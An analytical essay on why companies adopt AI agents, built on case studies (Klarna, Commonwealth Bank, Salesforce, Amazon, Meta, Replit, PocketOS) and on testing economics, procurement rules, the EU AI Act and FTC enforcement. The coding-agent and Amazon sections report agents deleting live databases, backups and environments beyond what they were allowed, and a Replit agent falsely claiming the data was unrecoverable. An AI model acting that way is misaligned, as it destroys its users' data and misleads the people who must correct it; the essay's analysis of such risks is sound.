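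CX Today's *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* rejects the common view that this was a retreat from AI. The chatbot still handled two-thirds of inquiries, and Klarna was still not replacing most employees who left. CX Dive also reported a 25% drop in repeat issues since the launch, which is hard to reconcile with a general decline in quality.

An average can hide the decline, however. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20% of customers used to come back with the same problem, whether it was simple or difficult. After the launch, the rate falls to 12% for the nine in ten customers with simple problems but rises to 42% for the others. The overall rate is then 15%, a 25% improvement, even though customers with difficult problems are more than twice as likely to come back as before. A company that looked mainly at cost and averages could easily miss this.

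Commonwealth Bank of Australia made a more straightforward mistake. It introduced a voice bot to sort incoming calls and handle simple queries, so that staff could concentrate on harder ones, according to Cyber Daily. In July 2025 it announced that it no longer needed 45 customer-service jobs. The bank claimed that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*. But the staff's union, the Finance Sector Union, described rising call volumes, offers of overtime and team leaders answering phones, in its article *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*.

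The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank confirmed to Information Age that it had been wrong to declare the jobs unnecessary. The bank let the affected staff stay, move to another role or leave voluntarily, according to iTnews' *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*.

The bank and the union could both have been right about the calls. If customers made 50,000 calls a week, the bot took 2,000 of them and demand then grew by 3,000, staff would have 51,000 calls to answer even though the bot worked as the bank described. The claimed reduction was also small. Divided among 45 people, 2,000 calls a week is about nine each per working day. If staff normally answered more than that, the bank could not have cut all 45 jobs without making the remaining staff busier. It could have found this out by running the bot for a few months before cutting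 any jobs. The bank reversed its decision about staffing, and the bot itself may have worked well.

Salesforce's cuts to its own support staff look similar, but the evidence of failure is much weaker. In September 2025 its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said he had cut the support team from 9,000 people to about 5,000. *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that AI agents and people were each handling about 1.5 million conversations, with "nearly identical" satisfaction scores. Few companies publish such comparisons on real work. If the agents received the easier requests, the result would be less favourable to them, because they should then have scored higher than the people.

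In December The Information reported that Salesforce executives were telling customers that Agentforce sometimes worked better when it relied less on language models. One executive, Sanjna Parulekar, mentioned the models' randomness and tendency to ignore instructions, according to The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models*. Salesforce denied that it had lost trust in the models. *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* quotes Madhav Thattai, who runs operations for Salesforce's AI business, as saying that models become less consistent as a process gets more complex, and that "90% consistency is not okay" in finance or healthcare. Salesforce therefore added a feature called Agent Script, in which a model talks to the customer while fixed rules carry out the steps that must be exact.

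Mistakes are less likely when reliable fixed rules handle most of the steps. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete a ten-step process without a mistake only 82% of the time. If fixed rules carry out eight of the steps, the figure rises to 96%.

These remarks are about the product and don't show that customers suffered when Salesforce cut its support staff. But Thattai also said that Salesforce's approach had developed as customers moved from experiments into production. The company had closed thousands of Agentforce deals by then, so some customers were helping to find the product's limits while using it for real work.

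### Orders from the top

Amazon makes AI tools for programmers and wants its own programmers to use them. Gizmodo reported that after Amazon introduced its coding agent, Kiro, in July 2025, it advised engineers to choose Kiro over outside products such as Claude Code, which some of them preferred. Employees said in the Financial Times' *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (2026) that Amazon also aimed to have 80% of developers use AI for coding at least once a week and closely tracked their progress.

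In mid-December, engineers at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, let the AI agent Kiro make changes to a system that customers use to manage their costs. The agent's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours, according to The Decoder. A senior employee said AWS had already had at least two such outages, in which engineers let an agent resolve a problem without intervening, and called them "small but entirely foreseeable".

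Amazon blamed user error and called the involvement of AI a "coincidence", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Amazon said the problem was access control, and that any developer tool or person with the same access could have caused the outage. That explanation is compatible with the AI agent having caused it, since the agent had too much access and nobody had to approve what it did. Amazon later addressed the missing approval with safeguards that included mandatory peer review and staff training.

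There is no evidence that the engineers involved in the outage used Kiro because of Amazon's weekly target. A developer could meet that target by asking an assistant for a few lines of code. The target may still have made people more casual about delegating work, but that is a guess.

Amazon's retail site also had outages, which show why it helps to separate advice from action. In March, Fortune (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting about them. Amazon replied that only one incident involved AI tools. In that case, an engineer had followed wrong advice that an agent took from an outdated internal wiki. The agent was working as an assistant, since the engineer made the change and had a chance to catch the mistake.

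Although Meta called its support tool an assistant, it could take actions. Tangermann (2026) reported in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* that Meta announced it in March 2026 as a way for Facebook and Instagram users to "resolve account problems". Meta had a plausible reason to build it, since people locked out of their accounts need help, and no outside vendor seems to have pushed for it. But attackers used it to get password-reset links for other people's accounts. Meta confirmed that the system had failed to verify email addresses during password resets, according to Muncaster (2026) in *Meta AI Bug Exposes Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts*.

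*Meta AI Support Breach* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that the attackers may have compromised 20,225 Instagram accounts and that the check was missing for six weeks. But *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the abuse went on for months, and that the trick worked only on accounts without two-factor authentication. An ordinary web form could have had the same fault, so the case is weak evidence about the model's judgement. It is much stronger evidence of poor testing, because a tester could have found the fault by asking for one reset link to be sent to an unrelated address.

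At a retreat in January 2026, Mark Zuckerberg and his senior staff at Meta devised Project OT, short for Organisation Transformation, in which agents would do much of the company's daily work, supervised by smaller teams. They explored cutting some teams by as much as 60%, according to Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*, an account of a Reuters investigation. Meta laid off 10% of its workforce in May, but Zuckerberg dropped a second round of cuts after staff revolted and productivity gains fell short of expectations, according to Slashdot's *How Meta's Plan To Replace Workers With AI Agents Fell Apart*. Staff particularly disliked a plan to record their keystrokes and mouse movements to train agents, TechSpot reported.

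Project OT is the clearest case of a company planning around agents before it had evidence that they could do the work. No salesperson appears in the story. But Zuckerberg responded to disappointing results by cancelling the second round, which prevented a bigger mistake.

Meta and its staff still disagree about how well AI moderates content. In November 2026 employees said that AI systems often misunderstood nuance, especially in languages other than English, and removed posts they should have left up. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. Meta did at least compare the systems with people, but its result is an average, so, as with Klarna, it could be correct even if the systems do badly in some languages. Separate results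 for each language would help settle the disagreement.

### Coding agents with access to live data

Both small-company cases began with people who wanted to use a coding agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was trying out an agent from Replit, a company that lets people build software by describing what they want. He had declared a freeze on changes, but the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It then told him he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself, Fortune (2025) reported.

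Lemkin had no demonstrated need for the agent, which is normal for an experiment. The more serious problem is that his experiment could reach live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that this "should never be possible". The company began to separate development databases from live ones automatically, improved its system for restoring data and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. Replit could have separated the databases before the accident, and doing so benefited every customer. Lemkin stayed fairly optimistic and called the experience part of a long journey, but said that he would now challenge an agent's claims about what it had done.

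Nine months later, a similar accident happened with a much better model. PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car-rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the code editor Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. The agent found a mismatch in some login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the live database and its recent backups. Crane recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the deletion took nine seconds. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage.

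PocketOS eventually got the data back, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"*. The Verge warns that some of the details came from the agent. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the safety rules it had broken. Such an explanation is poor evidence of what caused the accident, because a language model can write a plausible one whether or not it is true.

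Crane put more of the blame on the systems around the model. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Railway allowed a single command to delete a volume without confirmation, kept the backups on the same volume and issued access tokens with very broad permissions. Railway had also been promoting coding agents to its customers. Crane complained of an industry that "markets AI safety faster than it ships it". He had an interest in blaming his suppliers, and a more careful company would have kept a backup elsewhere. But his complaint is reasonable, because a host that encourages customers to use agents should expect that an agent will eventually send it a destructive command.

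Better models make such mistakes rarer, but the damage from each one depends on what the agent can access. If an agent sends a disastrous command once in 10,000 tasks, a company that gives it 50 tasks a day can expect an accident after about 200 days. A model ten times as reliable would extend that to about five and a half years, but it would be about 200 days again if the company also gave the agent ten times as much work. Backups stored elsewhere would make the accident much less serious.

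### How much did vendors contribute?

Klarna's deployment was probably not vendor-driven under the counterfactual definition. The company wanted to be first and would presumably have accepted a plain offer at a price that covered the cost. Commonwealth Bank decided for itself that it could do without 45 people. The PocketOS case is less clear. Crane wanted a coding agent anyway, but he might have used it differently if Railway had warned him plainly that one command could delete his backups. The information condition fails for the hosting service, though perhaps not for the agent.

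Amazon and Salesforce don't fit the definition well, because each both sold agents and used them. An Amazon engineer who prefers Claude Code but switches to Kiro is under pressure from a vendor that is also their employer. Such companies have an extra reason to deploy early, since they can advertise their own use to customers, but also an extra reason to be careful, since an embarrassing failure could damage sales.

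Cost-cutting is also hard to classify as push, pull or imitation. A wish to spend less on customer service may count as customer pull, but it doesn't show that a company needs an agent. Imitation could also have influenced some of these decisions, since Siemiatkowski and Zuckerberg both evidently wanted to lead their industries, but there is little public evidence for it.

### How common is failure?

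The most quoted failure rate comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report by MIT's Project NANDA, which stated that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. The report drew on a review of more than 300 publicly disclosed projects, interviews with representatives of 52 organisations and a survey of 153 senior leaders at conferences. It reported that 60% of organisations had evaluated AI systems built for a particular job, 20% had reached the pilot stage and 5% had successfully put one into production.

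The 95% therefore includes the 80% of organisations that never ran a pilot. Of the 20% that did, a quarter (5% of the total) succeeded, which is not unusual for new technology. The 95% also leaves out general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which did much better in the same research. Critics objected to the small sample and to the definition of success, which required a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. A project that saved staff an hour a week might not have counted. The researchers called the figures only directionally accurate, because they came from interviews rather than company accounts. Project NANDA also develops technology for networks of agents, so it had some interest in finding that existing tools fell short.

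Gartner forecast that companies will cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value and inadequate risk controls. With the forecast, it published a January 2025 poll of 3,412 people who attended a webinar. Of these, 19% said their organisation had invested significantly in agentic AI, 42% conservatively and 8% not at all, while the rest were waiting or unsure. These answers are about investment, not cancellation, so they don't support the 40% forecast. People who attend a research firm's webinar are also unlikely to be typical of managers.

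Nobody can check Gartner's forecast until the end of 2027, and the result will depend on what counts as a cancellation. Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* (2026) found that three-quarters of surveyed business leaders said they were adopting agentic AI, but only a small minority had it in meaningful production. Doubts about returns were keeping many projects in pilot. A project that stays in pilot indefinitely has failed in practice without being cancelled, so the forecast could prove too high even if most projects achieve nothing.

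Surveys differ widely on how many firms have abandoned AI projects. *Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data* (Hale, 2026) reported in November that over half had done so because of unclear goals. In June, CambrianEdge.ai had found that only 18% of organisations had abandoned or rolled back AI initiatives, according to *AI Rollback* (2026). Both figures cover AI in general, not agents specifically.

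Part of the difference could come from counting firms instead of projects. Suppose companies abandon one AI project in ten. A firm with two projects then has a 19% chance of having abandoned at least one, and a firm with seven has a 52% chance. Surveys of small and large firms could therefore produce figures like these even if the failure rate per project were the same. Neither figure measures the share of projects that fail, and a large company that has never abandoned one has probably tried only a few.

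### When cancellation is a good sign

A company that tests agents properly should expect to cancel many pilots. Suppose it tries 100 agents, of which 40 would be useful, and its tests are right 90% of the time. It will approve 36 useful agents and six useless ones, and cancel the other 58. If it skipped the tests and deployed all 100, it would cancel none at first, but it would have 60 useless agents in production. Compared with the 58% in this example, a 40% cancellation rate would be rather low.

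The CambrianEdge.ai survey suggests that some companies cancel too few AI projects. More than 80% of organisations reported no meaningful improvement in productivity from AI, but only 18% had abandoned or rolled back a project. Some of those that kept their projects may value other benefits or expect productivity gains later. However, 62% of organisations had no defined process for reviewing AI's work, so some may not notice when they should stop a project.

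The timing of cancellations matters more than their number. If Commonwealth Bank had compared the bot's effect with its staffing needs during a pilot, it could have dropped the job cuts before announcing them. Instead, 45 people spent weeks believing they would lose their jobs. In Gartner's forecast, a cheap experiment that ends after a month would count the same as a system withdrawn after it has harmed customers. The reason for cancelling also matters. A company that stops because its risk controls are inadequate has found the weakness before an accident, whereas one that stops because costs have risen may have planned badly.

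### Why public cases are a biased sample

The six cases became public in unusual ways. Lemkin and Crane posted about their own accidents, Commonwealth Bank's staff had a union, Amazon's employees talked to reporters, Meta sent out breach notices, and Siemiatkowski discussed Klarna's mistake in an interview. A company with no union, no leaks and no legal duty to report could have had an equally serious failure without outsiders hearing of it. Successful agents seldom make the news either, so dividing the known failures by the number of deployments would not give a meaningful failure rate.

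Lists of failures also mix agents with other technologies. *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026) describes how Ford put 350 experienced engineers back on vehicle quality in June 2026 after automated systems fell short. A Ford executive admitted that the company had mistakenly expected AI alone to produce a high-quality product. The story resembles Klarna's, but Ford had automated its quality checks over several years and the systems were not agents, so the case is not evidence about agents.

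Failures caused by cost-cutting are easier to see than those caused by vendor push, and this is the most important bias in judging who drives adoption. When a company cuts jobs and then restores them, the people affected notice and reporters have a story. A failure caused by vendor push may attract much less attention. If an accountancy practice receives an agent in a bundle and nobody finds a use for it, the practice just pays a slightly higher bill. Carlyle's decision to spend less on Copilot Studio, described earlier, became public only because a news site reported it.

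Executives' decisions clearly caused several of the best-known failures, but vendors' share of the unreported ones could be much larger. Suppose that cost-cutting and vendor push each cause 100 failures, and that reporters learn of 20 from cost-cutting and two from vendor push. The public would probably conclude that vendors were rarely to blame.

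## Who has a reason to test an agent before it goes live?

A company has a reason to test an agent before deploying it if the losses it expects to avoid exceed the cost of testing and waiting. Vendors can influence both amounts, and so can the company's own impatience.

### When a test pays for itself

Suppose an agent will earn a company $1 million if it works and cost it $3 million if it fails, mostly through wrong payments and lost customers. The company believes the agent works with probability *p*. A test costs $100,000 and shows with certainty whether the agent works.

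If the company tests first, it still earns the $1 million when the agent works, but it rejects a bad agent and avoids the loss. The test is therefore worth (1 − *p*)*L*, where *L* is the loss the company bears if the agent fails. It costs *c*, the price of the test, plus *d*, the cost of any delay. A company that would otherwise adopt the agent should test if

(1 − *p*)*L* > *c* + *d*.

When delay costs nothing, the company should test the agent unless it is at least about 96.7% sure of it (*p* ≥ 1 − 100,000/3,000,000).

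The $1 million gain doesn't appear in this condition because the company gets it either way. But it does determine who would adopt without a test. A company with *p* below 0.75 would expect to lose money by deploying the agent untested, so it has to test before it can sensibly buy. Only companies more confident than that might skip the test.

Suppose the vendor offers $150,000 off if the company signs before the end of the quarter, and the test would finish too late. Testing would then mean losing the discount, which raises the effective cost of the test from $100,000 to $250,000 and lowers the threshold to about 0.917. A company that is 93% sure would pay $100,000 to avoid an expected loss of $210,000, but it would not pay $250,000, so the discount leads it to skip the test.

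The company is behaving sensibly, since it expects to be $40,000 better off. But the discount only moves money from the vendor to the company. Skipping the test saves $100,000 and adds $210,000 in expected losses, so together the two are $110,000 worse off.

The vendor may not have meant to prevent the test. If it also thinks the test has only a 7% chance of ending the sale, $150,000 is a lot to give up to avoid the test, unless the contract is worth more than about $2 million. More likely, it wants the sale in this quarter's results, and the lost test is a side effect.

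The threshold also falls when other people bear some of the loss. If a failure would still do $3 million of damage but the company would bear only $1 million of it, the company tests only if *p* is below 0.90. If *p* is 0.93, it skips the test, and people outside the company, who had no say in that decision, face an expected loss of $140,000.

| Situation | The company tests if *p* is below | Decision at *p* = 0.93 |
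|---|---|---|
| It bears the whole $3 million and delay is free | 0.967 | Test |
| A $150,000 discount expires during the test | 0.917 | Skip |
| It bears only $1 million of the loss | 0.90 | Skip |
| It bears only $1 million and the discount expires | 0.75 | Skip |

Real tests are imperfect. If the test catches only 70% of bad agents, the threshold in the top row drops from 0.967 to 0.952. Few companies could estimate *p* reliably, so the model is useful mainly for showing the direction of each pressure's effect.

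### How push, pull and imitation change the sum

Sellers' claims raise *p*. This is harmless when the claims are accurate. If good evidence makes the company 98% sure instead of 93%, spending $100,000 to avoid an expected loss of $60,000 would be wasteful. But if the evidence is inflated and the true probability is 80%, the company skips a test that would have saved it $600,000 in expected losses. Inflated claims are probably more dangerous than deadlines, because a company that rushes to get a discount at least knows it is taking a risk.

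The size of *L* usually depends more on the work than on the seller. An agent that wrongly refuses refunds costs a shop's customers more than it costs the shop. Losses can also fall on people inside the company who didn't choose the agent. The executive who signs the contract may get the credit for a modern claims department, while the claims staff deal with the mistakes. The vendor is then selling to someone whose personal *L* is low.

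Agents that come bundled with other software or turned on by default are worse in one respect, because nobody weighs the costs and benefits, as at the accountancy practice described earlier. An agent that seems to cost nothing may also seem harmless, but the damage it can do depends on what it can access, not on its price.

Customer pull often makes testing cheaper. The furniture retailer had 500 old refund requests with known correct outcomes, so it could test the agent without creating data first. If that cut *c* from $100,000 to $20,000, the retailer would test unless it was more than 99% sure of the agent.

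But a customer with an urgent problem also has a high *d*. If the retailer's backlog costs it $50,000 a week, a three-week delay for testing costs as much as losing the discount did. Eager customers can therefore skip tests for the same reason as pressured ones, and several of the companies in the best-known failures were eager. Unlike a company facing a sales deadline, though, the retailer can test the agent while it works through the backlog, by having an employee approve each payment.

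Imitation can raise both *p* and *d*. The pump maker's director treats a competitor's purchase as evidence that agents work, and has more to lose by waiting because of the date of the next board meeting. The chief executive also loses less personally from a failed agent if the competitor's agent fails too.

The model predicts less testing when the vendor exaggerates, sets a deadline too short for a proper test, or turns the agent on without the buyer deciding to. By the same reasoning, a vendor can start a purchase without reducing testing if its salespeople give accurate error rates and leave the customer time to check them.

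### Quality that neither side can see

The economist George Akerlof explained in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) how hidden quality can ruin a market. His main example was the used car market, where sellers know which cars are bad but buyers can't tell.

Suppose half the agents on the market are good. A good agent is worth $100,000 to a customer and costs the vendor $60,000 to build and run, while a poor one is worth $10,000 and costs $5,000. Customers who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value of $55,000. That doesn't cover the cost of a good agent, so vendors stop selling them. Customers eventually realise this and pay no more than $10,000, even though a good agent sold for $80,000 would have left both customer and vendor better off.

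Agent washing makes this problem worse because it gives poor products the same name as good ones. Testing by customers helps, since those who can recognise a good agent will pay for it. Akerlof also discussed other remedies, including guarantees and brand names, both of which give the seller something to lose.

The comparison with used cars is imperfect because an agent's vendor, unlike a used car's owner, often doesn't know the quality of what it is selling. The vendor can't know how its agent will handle a particular shop's refunds until somebody tries it there, so the agent needs testing even if the vendor is honest.

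A customer still has a reason to test an agent that the vendor has already run on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks with known answers. Suppose an agent gets 99% of simple refund requests right and 79% of complicated ones. If nine in ten requests in the benchmark are simple, the vendor can truthfully report 97% accuracy. At a shop where half the requests are complicated, the same agent will be right 89% of the time, so its error rate will be almost four times the advertised rate.

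The other reason to test locally is to check the agent's permissions. A benchmark can measure whether an agent chooses the right refund, but not whether the shop has accidentally given it a login that can also delete orders. The damage at PocketOS depended on what its hosting company's access tokens allowed, which no score for the model would have shown. To find such a fault, the customer has to connect the agent to a copy of its own systems and see what the agent can do.

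### When vendors have more reason to test than customers

Vendors can spread the cost of a test over all their customers. Suppose a vendor sells the same agent to 1,000 companies, and there is a 5% chance of a fault that would cost each company $1 million. A company that tests alone would spend $100,000 to avoid an expected loss of $50,000, so none of them tests. But if the fault would also make every customer cancel a $50,000 contract, the vendor expects to lose $2.5 million, so it should test even if the test costs $2 million.

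A large vendor also sees many agents fail and learns where to look for other failures, while a customer buying its first agent may not know what to test. Adoption led by such a vendor could easily involve more testing than adoption by an enthusiastic customer who builds an agent over a weekend. For example, OpenAI's engineers include testing in the projects they run inside companies.

This argument depends on customers noticing the fault and being able to leave. A customer whose agent refuses some valid refunds may never find out, and one whose staff have reorganised their work around the agent may stay even if they do. Reputation also matters less to a start-up that will run out of money next year unless it grows, since it may have been sold or closed by the time customers complain. And the vendor will look mainly for faults that many customers share, because if it misses a fault that arises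 only from one shop's unusual way of storing orders, it loses at most one contract.

Splitting a loss between the customer and the vendor can leave neither with enough reason to test. In the earlier example of a $3 million loss and a $100,000 test, if both are 96% sure of the agent, the expected loss is $120,000, so somebody should test. But if the vendor has agreed to pay $2 million of any loss, its share of the expected loss is $80,000 and the customer's is $40,000, so neither will pay for the test alone. They would both gain by sharing its cost, which a contract can arrange.

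### What a contract can change

In a paid pilot, the customer pays for a limited trial and can leave at the end. If the vendor also keeps its discount open until the results are in, *d* falls back to zero, and the company that was 93% sure again has a reason to test. Agreeing to this is riskier for a vendor with a bad agent, which would lose the sale, than for one with a good agent, whose customer will probably buy anyway. Refusing to extend the deadline is therefore a warning sign, but only a slight one, because a salesperson with a quarterly target wants to close the deal early however good the product is.

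It helps if the customer pays for the pilot, because the vendor then doesn't have to recover its costs by turning every trial into a sale. The right to exit matters more. If the pilot becomes a three-year contract unless somebody cancels by a certain date, the customer is again adopting the agent by default. A safer contract ends the pilot automatically and requires a new signature to continue.

An acceptance test makes the decision less dependent on impressions. Before seeing any results, the customer writes down what the agent must achieve, and owes the full price only if the agent passes. A shop could require that the agent make no more than 15 errors on 500 old refund requests and no payment above £100 without an employee's approval. Without a standard set in advance, staff who have spent two months on a pilot may be tempted to accept whatever the agent achieved.

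Such a test measures common mistakes well but can easily miss rare disasters. An agent that does something disastrous once in 10,000 tasks has about a 95% chance of getting through 500 tasks without doing it. The shop still needs spending limits and backups, and it should deliberately try to make the agent break its rules.

Under outcome-based pricing, the customer pays for results instead of seats or the amount of work the agent does. A vendor that earns nothing from unresolved cases has a good reason to find out beforehand whether its agent can resolve them, and even to turn away a customer whose work doesn't suit the agent.

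The contract has to define the outcome carefully. Suppose a vendor earns £2 whenever its agent closes a refund request. If the agent pays £40 to somebody who isn't entitled to it, the shop loses £42 and the vendor still earns its £2. If the vendor must reimburse wrong refunds, it loses money once they exceed 5% of requests, even before counting the cost of running the agent. That gives the vendor a strong reason to prevent wrong refunds, but also a reason to make the agent refuse doubtful claims. Customers who are wrongly refused may give up, and their requests will count as closed. So the shop's staff should check a random sample of closed requests, including refusals.

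Outcome-based pricing can also make a purchase look free of risk, though it only spares the customer the fee when the agent fails. The customer still bears the other losses from a failure, and may test less because it assumes the vendor has tested more.

Liability caps often have the opposite effect. Software contracts commonly limit what the vendor must pay after a failure, for example to one year's fees. With a $200,000 annual fee, the vendor would pay at most $200,000 of a $3 million loss. Reputation aside, the vendor would have a reason to pay for a $100,000 test only if it thought the agent more likely to fail than to work. The customer bears the other $2.8 million, so its threshold stays at about 0.964. A cap therefore doesn't necessarily reduce testing, because it leaves most of the reason to test with the customer. It does more harm when losses above the cap fall on people who aren't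 party to the contract.

### How the US government buys AI

The American government has written many of these terms into its own purchasing rules. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025) is an April 2025 memorandum from Russell Vought, head of the Office of Management and Budget, which sets policy for federal agencies. It requires agencies to test proposed AI systems before awarding a contract, "to the greatest extent practicable", and encourages demonstrations in conditions close to real use.

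The rules for independent evaluations address the weakness of vendors' benchmarks by requiring agencies to use test data they have chosen themselves. The test data should resemble the data the system will handle in use, and the vendor should not have access to it, so that the vendor cannot prepare the system for the test. Vendors must provide enough access and time for the evaluation. An agency may let the vendor run the tests, but it must supervise closely and get results detailed enough for someone else to verify.

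Vought also encouraged agencies to pay for performance and to make vendors return to an earlier version of a system when a new one falls short. Agencies have to consider whether their measures capture the baseline and reflect what they want to achieve, which is close to asking for a demonstrated need. A footnote suggests that agencies favour vendors who avoid tying products together, requiring minimum spending and offering exclusive discounts. In the model, that would reduce the pressure to buy before a test is finished.

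These rules have a large gap where vendor push is strongest. Vought's memorandum exempts ordinary commercial software that has some AI built in, such as a word processor that suggests text, unless an agency uses the product mainly for its AI. The exemption is sensible for a spelling checker, which doesn't need a formal evaluation. But it could also cover an agent that arrives in an update to office software, and the agency would then have no duty under the memorandum to test the agent before using it.

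The rules cover contracts that agencies put out to bid from about the end of September 2025, after OpenAI and Anthropic made their $1 offers. But the rules also apply when an agency later uses an option to renew or extend an older contract, so an agency that extends a cheap trial this way has to meet them.

In October 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA) added a contract clause that does cover office software. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert by the law firm Wiley, the clause applies to agents, chatbots and document tools in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. It took effect on 19 October and overrides conflicting terms in a vendor's standard agreement. The GSA issued it as a change to its own purchasing policy, and formal rulemaking is still to come.

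The clause deals mostly with what happens after purchase. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that the government may run automated assessments of a model for truthfulness, safety and other qualities, and may suspend its use at any time. Contractors have seven days to report a material change that makes the system's answers worse or weakens its safeguards. These terms matter because an agent may be running on a different model a few months after it passed a test.

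A right to suspend an agent limits the damage from a failure once the agency notices it. In the model this lowers *L*, so an agency might reasonably do less testing beforehand. But a suspension can't recover a payment or restore a wrongly cancelled benefit. The clause also caps what a contractor owes for removing a system. Will put the cap at 25% of the affected order's value when the government ends a contract because of the contractor's failings. The agency would have to pay any removal costs above that, which gives it a reason to test before the system becomes hard to remove.

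Federal agencies face stricter rules for "high-impact" uses of AI, those that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. They had until 3 April 2026 to put safeguards in place, including testing before deployment, or stop using the AI. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found that several agencies had not finished and that others had changed how they classified their systems. The Energy Department, for example, reclassified Copilot and Copilot Studio at Oak Ridge National Laboratory as not high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements.

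That may have been correct. A laboratory employee who summarises a document with Copilot isn't deciding anyone's benefits. Copilot Studio is harder to classify because people use it to build agents, and the risk depends on what they build. In either case, an agency has a reason to re-examine a label if changing it would avoid a test. The Department of Veterans Affairs had four high-impact uses that it instead retired or moved back to an earlier stage, FedScoop reported. If it did so because of the safeguards, the rule worked as intended.

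### Europe has postponed most duties for high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers, who develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and on deployers, who use the systems in their work. Its strictest rules cover high-risk systems, such as those that screen job or loan applicants. The shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved the date for many systems to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026). High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as machinery, has until 2 August 2028. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the old deadline, according to the law firm Cooley.

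The delay also applies to deployers, whose duties are in section 3 of the Act's third chapter. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of that chapter. Once these duties apply, a bank that uses a high-risk agent will have to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the agent, monitor how it works and suspend it if it appears to present a serious risk. Some deployers, including public bodies, will also have to assess the agent's effects on people's rights before first using it.

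The Act makes the provider mainly responsible for testing a high-risk system before it reaches the market. A deployer's duties are mostly about careful use. This arrangement works for faults that affect every customer, but a provider can't test the permissions that a particular bank will give its agent. A company can also become a provider itself if it uses a general office agent to rank job applicants, because this turns the agent into a high-risk system. The company then takes on the provider's duties, including testing.

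The delay happened partly because companies didn't yet have the technical standards that would tell them how to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the bodies writing the standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management for providers, and were still developing the rest. Without a standard, a careful company may spend money on a test that a regulator later finds inadequate. But the delay removes a legal reason to test while vendors are selling agents hardest.

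Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that the duty to tell people they are dealing with a chatbot was not postponed and would still apply from August 2026. Disclosure might make customers check a bot's answers more carefully, but a company can comply with this duty without testing whether the answers are right.

### Penalties for false claims

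Laws against deception can make a buyer's estimate of *p* more reliable by punishing vendors who inflate it. In August 2025 the FTC, the American consumer-protection regulator, sued Air AI, which sold "conversational AI" and business coaching. The FTC alleged that Air AI falsely told small businesses they would make large profits and could get their money back. Air AI had also advertised that its product could replace human customer-service staff. According to the complaint, some customers lost as much as $250,000, and the company rarely honoured its refund guarantee.

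A refund guarantee is one remedy when customers can't judge a product's quality before buying, because a vendor with a bad product should be unwilling to offer it. But it works only if customers can enforce it. Air AI's guarantee may have led customers to skip checks, since it seemed to protect them from any loss.

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) counted the Air AI case as the FTC's twelfth about exaggerated AI claims since 2024. The firm thought it might be the first consumer-protection action over the marketing of agentic AI or over claims that AI could replace employees. Air AI settled in March 2026. CFO Dive reported that the court order included an $18 million judgment, but the FTC suspended most of it because the operators could not pay. They paid $50,000, a fifth of what a single customer may have lost. The settlement also banned Air AI and its owners from selling business opportunities,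 which may deter others more than the payment does.

The case shows that liability achieves little against a vendor with no money. A large company has assets that a court can take, so the threat of a penalty gives it a reason to check its claims. A start-up with few assets has little to lose by overpromising, so its customers have the most reason to run their own tests. Enforcement was also slow. The FTC alleged that the deception began by February 2023, two and a half years before it sued.

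The FTC has become more lenient about some kinds of AI case. According to a legal commentary published by Mondaq in March 2026, it has largely stopped acting against companies for what their products can do. It set aside its order against Rytr, a writing assistant that could generate fake reviews. But Rytr's offence was supplying a tool that others could misuse, and the FTC still acts against companies that lie to customers about how well their products work. Sayyed (2026), commenting on a policy statement that the FTC proposed in July, listed four other companies it had pursued over claims about AI performance and supported the principle that AI is not exempt from the law on deception. In August the FTC (2026) finalised orders under which Cox Media Group and two other firms will pay $930,000 for falsely describing an AI marketing service.

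Companies that use agents may also have to answer for what the agents do. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, an opinion column from October 2026, described a speech in which FTC chair Andrew Ferguson rejected the idea that a company can blame its AI tool for following instructions. If the FTC acts on this, a company that deploys an agent will bear some of the loss the agent causes consumers. In the earlier example, that would move the company's *L* from $1 million back towards $3 million and make a test worthwhile again.

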